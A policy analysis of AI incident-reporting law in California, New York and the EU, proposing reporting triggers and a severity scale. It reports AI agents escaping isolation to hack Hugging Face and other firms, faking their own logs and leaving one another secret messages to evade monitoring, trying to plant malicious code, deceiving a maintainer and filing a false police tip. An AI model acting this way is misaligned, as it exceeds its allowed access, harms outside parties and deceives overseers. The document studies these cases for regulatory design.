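SB 53 covered more incidents two months before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, sets out the earlier wording. Theft of model weights was reportable even if nobody was hurt. Loss of control was reportable if it damaged "rights in money or property", and deception of the developer was reportable without any proof of catastrophic risk.

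By September all three had the conditions that are now law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis with the same title, written for the hearing on 11 September, lists the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. One change limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The catastrophic threshold became easier to meet, falling from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50, but no 2026 case came near either number.

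New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as first passed in June 2025, set a hazard threshold. It covered known cases of critical harm and incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The bill listed the kinds of incident that could count as such evidence, including a model autonomously doing something a user had not requested. Its weakness was that developers had to judge whether their own incidents showed an increased risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

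Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a text nearly identical to California's, and that legislators negotiated a few stricter terms back in. Those terms did not include a stricter trigger, and the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the first version and copies California's four triggers almost word for word. Illinois followed with SB 315. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an overview from the Center for European Policy Analysis, says that bill uses essentially the same definition.

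### Which state laws are in force

As of December 2026, California's reporting duty is the only one of the three in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal for reports, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York's duty begins on 1 January 2027, according to the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and Illinois's begins at the start of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta.

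Federal law does not appear to have displaced any of these state rules. President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The order authorises federal lawsuits against states, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025), but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November 2026 that they had found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report these events, and that US reporting rests largely on state rules.

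California and New York also allow a state agency to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may comply with instead of the state's reporting rule. New York requires the federal standard to be at least substantially equivalent to its own. The October 2026 federal guidance could qualify only if it set a reporting standard that strict.

### The EU's four harms

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The duty has applied since August 2025. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

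- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This too is a harm threshold, though much lower than California's. It includes damage to property, and one victim is enough.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI's decision to report does not establish that it had a duty to. Fischer and Presta note that one could argue the intrusion caused none of the four harms. They add that the Commission has interpreted serious incidents to include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance does not bind courts. The no-harm argument is strong for death and infrastructure but weaker for the other two harms, because the agents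 obtained some private data and copied private code. If the data included personal information about Europeans, a lawyer could cite data protection law as an obligation that protects fundamental rights. Whether the harm to property was "serious" depends on what Hugging Face lost and spent.

It is also disputed whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model before its provider places it on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, which does not describe an agent escaping from a closed test well. On this reading, most of what happened at Hugging Face falls outside the Act, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the activity.

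Recital 115 supports the opposite reading, because it expects a report when either the development or the use of a model causes a serious incident. So do the Commission's guidelines, which count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run. But a recital cannot override an article, and the guidelines are not binding. The better argument for a duty to report may be that OpenAI does sell GPT-5.6 Sol, though it would be odd for the duty to depend on a model that accounted for about 5% of the activity.

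### The seven cases under each test

In the table, "disputed" means the wording supports opposing answers, and "unclear" means too few facts are public to apply the wording. The state column covers SB 53 and also the New York and Illinois laws as they will stand in 2027.

| Case | State laws | SB 53 draft, July 2025 | RAISE Act as first passed | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hugging Face | **Disputed** (officials say no) | Probably | Probably | **Disputed** |
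| 2. Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests | No | Probably | Probably | **Disputed** |
| 3. AISI's cyber tests | No | No | Probably | Probably not |
| 4. Medicare portal | No, on known facts | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 5. DseWiki | Probably not | **Disputed** | **Disputed** | Probably not |
| 6. Visa forms and police tip | No | No | No | No |
| 7. Gemini and three companies | No, on known facts | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

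Fischer and Presta similarly write that no breakout has clearly met the threshold in the state laws. On cases 4 and 7, they add that the Australian site was a portal for Medicare statistics and that Gemini hacked the three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Neither fact suggests an injury.

AISI's tests show how much the exact wording matters. One agent deceived a software maintainer at length, but the fourth trigger covers only deception of the model's developer. Even the broad draft of July 2025 would not have covered this case, because nobody lost money or property and the person deceived was a stranger.

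### Why California did not count Hugging Face

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

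The officials are plainly right about the first three triggers, because the intrusion injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. The fourth is harder to judge. According to Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception that subverts a developer's monitoring. METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, after Snow had spoken. To meet the trigger, the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute's definition of that risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and the agents did both. But the definition also requires a plausible path to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and agents trying to pass a test did not obviously create one. A developer could have reported in good faith under this trigger, though a court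 could still have sided with Cal OES.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The office of Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 and have since called for strengthening SB 53.

When California sued OpenAI in November, it alleged that the company had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.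 The number is still an allegation, but if it is accurate, California learned of dozens of losses of control through an investigation, even though its reporting law had been in force since January.

### Harm, hazard or a fixed list

A harm threshold has the advantage of producing few reports, and it leaves less to argue about because outsiders can check facts such as an injury or a deleted database. A legislature could also lower the threshold. If California restored property damage to its third trigger, cases 1 and 2 would probably become reportable. Case 3 would still not be, even though its outcome depended on a volunteer who refused a piece of code, because a harm threshold does not distinguish an operator whose safeguards worked from one that was lucky.

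International civil aviation classifies events by hazard as well as harm. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty framework for air accident investigation, sorts events into three classes. An accident involves death, serious injury, major damage to the aircraft or its disappearance. A serious incident (in aviation's sense, which is unrelated to the EU's four harms) involves circumstances indicating a high probability of an accident. An ordinary incident is any other event that affects or could affect safe operation. According to a note in the Annex, an accident and a serious incident differ only in their result. If two airliners miss each other by a few metres, that is a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. The definitions apply from the moment someone boards with the intention of flight, so they cover test flights as well as scheduled ones.

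The phrase "high probability of an accident" is hard to apply to AI. Aviation investigators have decades of data on how often a given failure ends in a crash, but nobody has comparable data for an agent that has left its test environment. Engineers could disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack was a near-catastrophe or was never going to do more than steal test answers. If a law borrows the Annex 13 test unchanged, the developer will make that judgement about its own model, under commercial pressure and often within days.

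The United States reduces this problem by listing specific events that aircraft operators must report. Under 49 CFR 830.5, an operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and of other events, including a malfunction or failure of the flight control system, a crew member's inability to perform normal duties because of injury or illness, a fire in flight, and the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays. The crew knows when the flight controls have failed, and the operator must report the failure even if nobody was hurt, without having to estimate how close the aircraft came to crashing.

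A list suits AI incidents because an operator can usually establish early what its agent did, well before it understands why or how bad the result could have been. Aviation's list grew out of many investigated accidents, but an AI list written today would rest on about a year of cases, most of them in cybersecurity tests, and would miss new kinds of incident. A legislature can reduce that risk by adding a general hazard clause after the list and letting the regulator amend the list by regulation.

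Research on AI reporting has drawn on the same industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems from safety-critical fields and considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that frontier AI, like aviation and civilian nuclear power, needs a mandatory regime, but would apply it only after deployment. Cases 1, 2 and 3 all arose in testing, so this limit would now exclude the best-documented incidents.

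### Reporting events that did no harm

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use in its September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* uses "near miss" for any event that could have caused harm but did not, which includes AISI's case. The model clause instead classes that case as an incident that did no harm, and uses "near miss" for an event in which the operator kept control. The argument for reporting is much stronger for incidents that did no harm than for near misses as the clause defines them.

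The main argument for requiring reports before any harm occurs is that harmless events come before harmful ones. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular agent activity in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents on DseWiki were also active by early June. A regulator that had received a report of either could have asked what the company was doing about it. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack, but a harm threshold would have delayed those questions until after the damage was done.

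SB 53's stated purpose also supports a reporting threshold below bodily injury. The legislature found that timely reports let the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge in frontier artificial intelligence models that may pose a threat". A capability that emerges in a test will usually have injured no one, so if the law requires a report only after bodily injury, the government will learn of the capability late or from a newspaper. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's hacks, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

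Opponents argue first that these tests exist to provoke failure. They say a developer that switches off its filters and orders a model to hack expects bad behaviour, and that a duty to report it would punish the companies that test hardest. This is a good reason to exempt conduct that stays inside a mock environment, as paragraph 5 of the model clause does. But the exemption should not cover every event that begins in a test, because a test can affect outsiders, as OpenAI's evaluation affected Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

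Some cases fall between the two. KQED describes a test in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then also sought access to the wider internet. The breakout needs no report because the researcher asked for it. Anything the model did beyond that is reportable if nobody asked for it, and the operator's written scope for the test should determine which actions were requested.

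A mandatory report would mostly not duplicate reports under cyber rules, because the duties mostly fall on different companies. KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but the company whose agent did the hacking has no matching duty to tell the public. The victim may not know it has anything to disclose, as happened in case 2. Cyber rules would also not cover an agent that deceives a supervisor without entering anyone's system. Cal OES's remark about cybersecurity incidents suggests the objection that cyber rules already deal with hacking and make a second report redundant, but where the two duties do overlap, one filing can satisfy both.

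Another objection is that developers may look less hard for incidents if they must report what they find. Anthropic searched its old transcripts without being legally required to. No threshold can remove this risk, which depends on how the law treats companies that report candidly and those that fail to look. A harm threshold has the same problem, because a developer that never examines its logs can also miss the damage its agents did.

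The strongest objection to requiring operators to report every failed safeguard is that the few important reports could go unread among thousands of others.

### Estimating the number of reports

The 2026 cases allow a rough estimate for testing, based on Anthropic's July count (6 of 141,006 runs, forming three incidents) and AISI's count (10 of 122 runs). The estimate counts AISI's "few" connected lines of behaviour as three incidents.

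The calculation also assumes that six developers each carry out 150,000 test runs a year in which an agent might reach the internet. That figure is slightly more than the number of runs Anthropic reviewed, and no public source shows that it is typical. In the middle scenario, 1,000 of each developer's runs resemble AISI's, with a difficult task and an open internet connection, and the rest resemble Anthropic's.

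| Scenario | Runs with a reportable event, per year | Reports per year, if related runs form one incident |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rate for every run | about 38 | about 19 |
| AISI's rate for 1,000 runs per developer, Anthropic's for the rest | about 530 | about 170 |
| AISI's rate for every run | about 74,000 | about 22,000 |

The last row is an upper limit, reached only if every developer copied AISI's conditions in all its tests and corrected nothing afterwards. The middle row is more plausible, and we can compare it with California's allegation against OpenAI. If the 80 alleged losses of control happened within one year and each of the six developers had as many, the total would be about 480. This checks only the order of magnitude, because the allegation doesn't specify a period and "lost control" may cover events that no sensible rule would make reportable.

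On these figures, a regulator would receive between a few dozen and a few hundred reports a year from testing, or at most about two each working day. A small expert staff could read them all. The true number could be higher, because the counts include only incidents that someone found. Reports would also arrive unevenly because related runs tend to fail together, and a month with few reports could be followed by one with fifty.

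The estimate leaves out ordinary business use, where the BeyondTrust figures make the objection that there would be too many reports much more convincing. A mandatory duty that covered every customer's agent from the start would overwhelm the regulator with reports of deleted files and unwanted emails. A legislature can apply the duty first to frontier developers and evaluators, and require other operators to report only when serious harm has occurred.

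### A combined trigger

The following draft starts with a fixed list and adds a hazard test for unforeseen events. It uses the definitions in the model clause, including the rule that related actions count as one incident.

> 1. A frontier developer or an evaluator must report a loss-of-control or manipulated-agent incident in which an AI agent:
> (a) enters, alters or disrupts an outside party's system without that party's permission;
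> (b) leaves an environment built to isolate it, or uses network access that its operator meant to deny;
> (c) falsifies records, or disables or deceives the operator's monitoring or a human supervisor;
> (d) publishes malicious code, or tries to place it where outsiders could run it; or
> (e) causes death, bodily injury, or serious loss of money, property or data.
> 2. It must also report any other incident or near miss in which serious harm was highly probable.
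> 3. The duty applies during training, testing, internal use and public use. Other operators must report only incidents under paragraph 1(e).
> 4. The regulator may add items to the list or remove them by regulation.

Six of the seven cases would be reportable, including AISI's, where the attempt to insert malicious code meets 1(d). DseWiki qualifies under 1(b) if the agents had permission only to read from the internet. The false police tip and the visa forms do not qualify. They are still incidents, and a regulator may want to know how many occur, but a total in a periodic summary would be enough. PocketOS would have to report its lost database under 1(e) if the loss was serious.

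Item (c) will cause the most argument. Models often misstate what they have done, and a developer could fairly ask whether every false claim to have finished a task counts as deceiving a supervisor. The significance test in the model clause does not exclude such claims, since misleading a supervisor is one of its three grounds. The regulator should therefore issue guidance limiting item (c) to deception that hides an action from the people or tools responsible for stopping it. California's fourth trigger is aimed at the same conduct but requires proof of a catastrophic risk, which item (c) does not. Faked activity logs would be reportable under item (c) as soon as the developer found them.

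## Grading severity

On the middle estimate above, a regulator would receive about 170 reports a year from testing alone. It can't investigate all of them, and an intrusion into live systems needs a faster report than an email an agent sent by mistake. Once an incident meets the reporting threshold, its grade determines how quickly the report is due, how senior the officials who handle it should be, and whether the regulator opens an investigation.

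Some emergency systems don't grade severity. In 2018 the international humanitarian agencies replaced three levels of emergency with a single yes-or-no decision, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026). This suits agencies that mainly need to decide whether to mobilise, but a regulator using the same system would have to treat every reportable incident alike.

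### How the nuclear scale works

The best-known precedent is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event is. Level 0 events have no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are "incidents", and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Each step up is a roughly tenfold increase in severity.

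A rater assesses the event against three criteria and takes the highest result:

- **People and the environment.** This criterion covers radiation doses and releases of radioactive material. For large releases, the rater converts the material into an equivalent quantity of iodine-131. Level 5 corresponds to hundreds to thousands of terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity), and level 7 to more than several tens of thousands.
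- **Barriers and control.** This covers damage inside a plant, even if little escapes, and goes no higher than level 5. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is at level 5 because it severely damaged the reactor core, although the release was small.
- **Defence in depth.** This covers events in which safeguards failed but nothing worse followed. It goes no higher than level 3.

Defence in depth is the most useful of these for AI because it grades events that harmed nobody. At most facilities other than power reactors, the rater works out how bad the event could have been if every safeguard had failed, then counts the independent safety layers that remained.

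| Safety layers left | Worst case was level 5 to 7 | Worst case was level 3 or 4 | Worst case was level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a door lock fails at a plant that sterilises medical equipment with a powerful radioactive source. A worker who walked in could receive a fatal dose, which would be a level 4 accident. If nobody walks in and one other safety layer still works, the event is level 2. The rater can add one level for aggravating factors, for example if a single fault disabled several safeguards or staff ignored procedures.

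Power reactors have a similar table, based on how likely the triggering event was and how much of the relevant safety system still worked. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain, which disabled several safety systems but released no radiation, is rated level 3.

### What went wrong at Fukushima

INES works much less well while an accident is still unfolding. A tsunami knocked out the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011. Japan's nuclear regulator rated the accident level 4 on 12 March, level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April. France's nuclear safety authority had already called it a level 6 on 15 March. The largest releases had happened weeks before the final rating, so the public could easily have mistaken a better estimate for a worsening accident.

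The design of the scale contributed to the delay. The top levels depend on an estimate of how much material escaped, which was hard to make because monitoring around the plant was damaged. Ratings based on defence in depth stop at level 3, so the loss of cooling could not justify a higher level without evidence of damaged fuel or a release. The regulator also rated the reactors separately in March and the whole site as one event in April. Level 7 has no upper limit, so Fukushima has the same rating as Chernobyl, although the regulator estimated the Fukushima release at about a tenth of the size.

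The low early rating didn't delay the evacuation. On 12 March, while the accident was rated level 4, the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. Nuclear operators and governments use a separate set of emergency classes to direct action during an event. An AI regime should likewise not make emergency action wait for a grade.

### Existing proposals for AI

Stix and colleagues classify loss of control on two axes. Severity is the number of people affected and how badly the event affects them. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to interrupt the harm it has already set in motion. They distinguish three degrees:

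- A "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain.
- "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The boundary between the first two degrees is $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues based this figure on a 2011 US government risk assessment, which classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. No public estimate puts any of the seven cases near this sum, so on present evidence they are all Deviations. One of the *Playbook*'s own examples is also a Deviation, in which an OpenAI agent bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. A regulator needs to distinguish that purchase from the intrusion into Hugging Face, but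 the taxonomy was designed to reserve the term "loss of control" for events of national importance, not to make this distinction.

The two axes are more promising than the boundary, but the *Playbook* lacks separate data for them. Only 12 of the 40 scenarios it identified were concrete enough to cost, and it uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. The formula for both is:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

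Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62 on each axis and damage of $1 million scores 41, so every scenario has two identical scores. Stix and colleagues consider this a fair approximation for the catastrophes they plotted. It would fail for an incident that caused little damage but was very hard to stop, and a regulator would particularly want to hear about those.

Gruetzemacher grades incidents by the response they require. Class 0 incidents require measures such as isolating the system or using an automatic kill switch. Class 1 incidents require shutting down parts of national networks or denying the AI system computing power. Class 2 incidents require governments to shut down power supplies and other critical infrastructure, or to coordinate shutdowns across borders. A regulator should also tie each grade to an action. But Gruetzemacher designed his classes for catastrophes, so all seven cases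 would be in class 0 or below the scale.

Gomez and colleagues come closest to a working procedure, with eight criteria applied in order to decide whether an incident needs an international response. One step scores the harm in each category from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and a 4 or 5 in any category leads to escalation. When they tried the procedure on ten real incidents, it worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-backed hacking campaign, but they found the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for large-scale manipulation and psychological harm.

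They have less evidence on loss of control. They report that definitions of it are underdeveloped, and they tested only one case. In February 2026 an AI coding agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The harm scored only 2 or 3 because it affected one person. The case also did not trigger immediate escalation, which applies when a developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene, correct or shut down its system. The case met only the last criterion, for near misses and hazards, on the grounds that such retaliation could do severe harm if many agents engaged in it.

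One case is not enough to show that harm scales fit loss of control poorly. But AISI's tests and the police tip would score low for the same reason. Harm scales, like harm thresholds, don't account for luck.

### An illustrative scale

The scale below uses four questions. As with INES, the overall grade is the highest of the four results. The scores are not added together, because a quick shutdown could then offset permanent damage.

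| Grade | How far did the agent get outside its limits? | Which safeguards were left? | How reversible were the effects? | Could the operator stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It tested a limit but did not pass it | At least two, or serious harm was not possible | There was nothing to undo | A control stopped it at once, or it was a single act |
| 1 | It stayed within the operator's systems or used public channels, such as a web form | One | People could undo them fully | The operator stopped it within a day |
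| 2 | It entered or altered one outside party's system | None | Some data, work or money was lost for good, or private information got out | It continued for more than a day |
| 3 | It entered or altered several parties' systems, or one that many others depend on | – | A person or an essential service suffered serious, lasting harm | The operator tried and failed, or an outsider had to stop it |
| 4 | Nobody can list all the systems it reached | – | Many people suffered serious, lasting harm | Every attempt to stop it has failed |

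The second question works like defence in depth and counts only independent safeguards that the operator had arranged. It can give at most grade 2, so that an event that did no harm cannot outrank a disaster. INES shows the danger of such a limit while an event is still going on. The fourth question reduces that danger, because an agent that nobody can stop reaches grade 4 before anyone has measured the damage.

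The last two questions are based on a four-part test of reversibility by Gomez and colleagues. In that test, a rater judges whether anyone can halt the harmful process, whether the responsible party can regain control, whether it can restore the technical systems, and whether society can return to its earlier state. If control is permanently lost, Gomez and colleagues treat all later damage as irreversible. They expect a rater to answer the question about halting the process within hours, while the one about society may take years.

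The first grade should therefore be provisional. Gomez and colleagues recommend starting from the worst case consistent with the first reports and revising it as evidence arrives, because an authority that starts too low may lose options it cannot get back. Japan's regulator started low at Fukushima and revised upwards. Starting high risks false alarms, and how much harm they do depends on what the grade triggers. An overestimate that takes up a few days of a senior official's time does little harm, but one that leads to an unnecessary public warning does more.

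For reportable incidents, the grades could work as follows. Grade 1 carries the ordinary deadline and goes to a case officer. Grade 2 carries a shorter deadline, and a senior technical reviewer decides whether to investigate. Grade 3 carries the shortest deadline, goes to the head of the agency and opens an investigation automatically. Grade 4 also brings in the national emergency authorities.

### Rating three cases

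Two careful raters would give the Hugging Face incident (case 1) the same grade, although their reasoning would differ. The agents entered live systems that many developers depend on, which is grade 3 on the first question. The isolation had failed and OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until 19 July, so no safeguard was left (grade 2). Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but nobody can undo the copying of private data and code (grade 2).

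The raters would disagree about whether OpenAI could stop the agents. OpenAI could have shut down its own test at any time, but it did not know it had reason to until 20 July, twelve days after the agents first reached the public internet. One rater would choose grade 2 because the conduct continued for more than a day. The other would choose grade 3 because Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. The scale uses elapsed time because a rater who considered only what OpenAI had the power to do would choose a grade below 2. The result is grade 3 either way.

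AISI's tests (case 3) are harder to grade because raters could disagree about the safeguards. The agents used public channels and entered nobody's system, and their accounts and messages can be deleted, both of which are grade 1. For the safeguards, one rater would choose grade 2, on the grounds that none was left and only the maintainer's refusal kept the malicious code out of the project. The other would choose grade 1, counting AISI's general monitoring, which detected the activity, as one remaining safeguard.

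They could also disagree about duration. The unauthorised actions ran from 25 to 28 July, which is grade 2 if they form one incident. If each line of behaviour is a separate incident, some may have lasted less than a day. Grade 2 suits the attempt to insert malicious code better, because monitoring that raises an alert after the code is public would not have prevented the harm. The choice matters because no senior reviewer would look at the case at grade 1.

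For the false police tip (case 6), the first question gives grade 1, because Claude used a public form. The police spam filter caught the tip, so there was nothing to undo, and Claude submitted only one, so there was nothing to stop. Raters would disagree about whether serious harm was possible. One would say that a vague sighting could at worst waste an investigator's time, and would leave the case at grade 1. The other would say that a false statement about a killing could send the police to an innocent person's home. This rater would choose grade 2, because the filter belonged to the police and Anthropic had no safeguard left.

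Grade 1 seems right, because officers would normally check such a tip before acting on it, but the second rater's view is reasonable. The 20 visa applications are also grade 1 if the agents submitted them within a day, but the public accounts do not establish whether they did.

| Case | Outside its limits | Safeguards left | Reversibility | Stopping it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hugging Face | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 or 3 | **3** |
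| 3. AISI's malicious code attempt | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 | **1 or 2**, better 2 |
| 6. False police tip | 1 | 0 or 2 | 0 | 0 | **1 or 2**, better 1 |

A regulator might also look at the visa forms and the police tip together. Gomez and colleagues would combine incidents that share a root cause if they occur within about 30 days of each other for a shared technical cause, or up to 90 days for similar behaviour in different models. Several grade 1 incidents at one developer could then justify attention that none would receive alone.

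Occasional disagreements of one grade between raters are tolerable. Before attaching legal consequences to the scale, a regulator could give the same 20 case files to several raters and see how often they agree. It could then publish the difficult cases with its reasoning, so that later raters follow the same approach.

### No equivalent of radiation dose

In the upper half of INES, raters measure physical quantities, such as a release in terabecquerels, that have no counterpart in AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD.AI article on discussions at the AI Action Summit, tells readers to "beware the analogy" with nuclear power and aviation, where thresholds are precise and rest on probabilities. Nothing supports a claim that grade 3 on the illustrative scale is ten times as serious as grade 2, so nobody should average the grades or add them up to compare companies.

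The objection is weaker for the lower half of INES, where a rater can rate an incident as high as level 3 by counting safeguards, without measuring a dose. However, the reliability of an AI safeguard is much less certain than that of a pump or a lock in a nuclear plant, and two filters built on the same model may miss the same thing. A rater who counts them as two independent layers will grade the incident too low. If an operator cannot show that two safeguards are independent, the rater should count them as one.

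Many other features of an AI incident can be counted, such as outside systems entered, records copied and hours before the operator stopped the agent. European financial regulation already uses quantities like these to grade computer failures. Gomez and colleagues explain that a failure affecting a critical service can count as "major" if it passes a limit such as 100,000 clients, 24 hours or €100,000 in losses. An AI regulator has too few cases to choose good limits now, but it could record the quantities from the start and set limits later.

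### Operators that rate themselves low

An operator will often want a low grade because a high one brings an investigation. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers usually see the early signs of danger before anyone else and have the least incentive to report them. Even an honest first assessment can be too mild. Anthropic, for example, later judged its July incidents more harshly than it had at first.

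Moving the decision to the regulator is necessary, but the regulator also needs the underlying facts. The early ratings at Fukushima came from a regulator and were still too low. The law should require the operator to answer the four questions with evidence and the regulator to set the grade. The affected party should be able to submit its own answers, because it may have separate records of what the agents did, as Hugging Face did. The regulator should also re-rate a random sample of the incidents that operators grade 0 or 1, since no outsider would otherwise check them.

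If an operator cannot say how long an agent was active or what it copied, the regulator should grade the incident on the worst case consistent with the known facts. Otherwise, operators with the poorest logs would receive the lowest severity grades.

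## Who reports, to whom, by when and with what content

When OpenAI found out that its agent had hacked Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it had no rule on whom to notify or how quickly. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that staff had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notification was at their own discretion and said they would welcome a legal duty to notify. A law that creates this duty has to specify who reports, to which authority, by when and with what content.

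### What each party can see

The facts of an incident are usually spread across several organisations. TechRadar notes that developers can see what their agents said and which tools they called, but only the organisation whose systems received those calls can see their effects.

A developer holds the model's transcripts, which often include its written reasoning, and can search every stored run. Only Anthropic could have scanned its 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A developer also knows how it trained the model and whether the same behaviour has appeared in other tests.

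An outside evaluator writes the instructions or builds the test network, so it knows what the agent was supposed to do and which connections it left open on purpose. Anthropic believed the machines in its capture-the-flag tests were offline, but its partner Irregular was better placed to check. In the Gemini case, an outside laboratory ran the test, so it may have had the first evidence.

A cloud host can see accounts, payments and network traffic, but rarely their purpose. DseWiki's moderator could see only the internet addresses behind the edits, most of them in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft could have matched those addresses to a customer, but a host usually can't tell an agent from ordinary software without reading its customers' data.

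A business customer knows which accounts and permissions it gave the agent. If a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor keeps the step-by-step record of what the agent did, while the customer keeps the logs of its own cloud and data systems.

The affected party has the best view of the damage but may not know that an AI agent caused it, or whose agent it was. Hugging Face could reconstruct the agents' actions in detail but could not name their operator. Other victims, like the first two organisations that Anthropic reached, do not notice the incident at all.

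### Who should file

The operator should file the report, because it knows what limits it set and can notice first when an agent breaks them. If the operator didn't develop the model, it should also tell the developer at once, and the developer should add what it knows about the model to the report.

California's SB 53 requires only the frontier developer to report, and the duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". That includes an incident at an evaluator or a customer, but only after the developer discovers it, and the law does not require the evaluator or customer to tell the developer. They can report voluntarily through California's channel for members of the public.

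Contracts can fill part of this gap. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and each vendor's responsibilities. But a contract between a developer and an evaluator gives no rights to a third party whose systems their agent enters, so a statute still has to set the basic duty.

A cloud host should have a narrower duty to forward a victim's complaint within a day to the customer using the reported address, and to identify that customer to the regulator on request. An affected party should have the right to report but no new duty to do so, because it never agreed to take part. The operator and developer could also file jointly, provided the report names both. Otherwise, each may assume the other has filed.

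### Who receives reports

**California.** Cal OES must review developers' reports. Under the section of the code reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, Cal OES or the attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, and from 2027 Cal OES must produce an annual summary with anonymised information. The section gives Cal OES no power to demand further facts, question staff or order a developer to stop a test. A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but does not have to. These limits could change. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November the state published recommendations for further AI safety legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers.

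**New York.** Reports will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

In the European Union, reports on general-purpose models go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Act lets the Commission, which includes the AI Office, request documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers allowed the AI Office to open an investigation when it found OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient. Cal OES could not have done so under its reporting section. Under a separate duty in Article 73 of the Act, reports on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit decisions, go to national market surveillance authorities.

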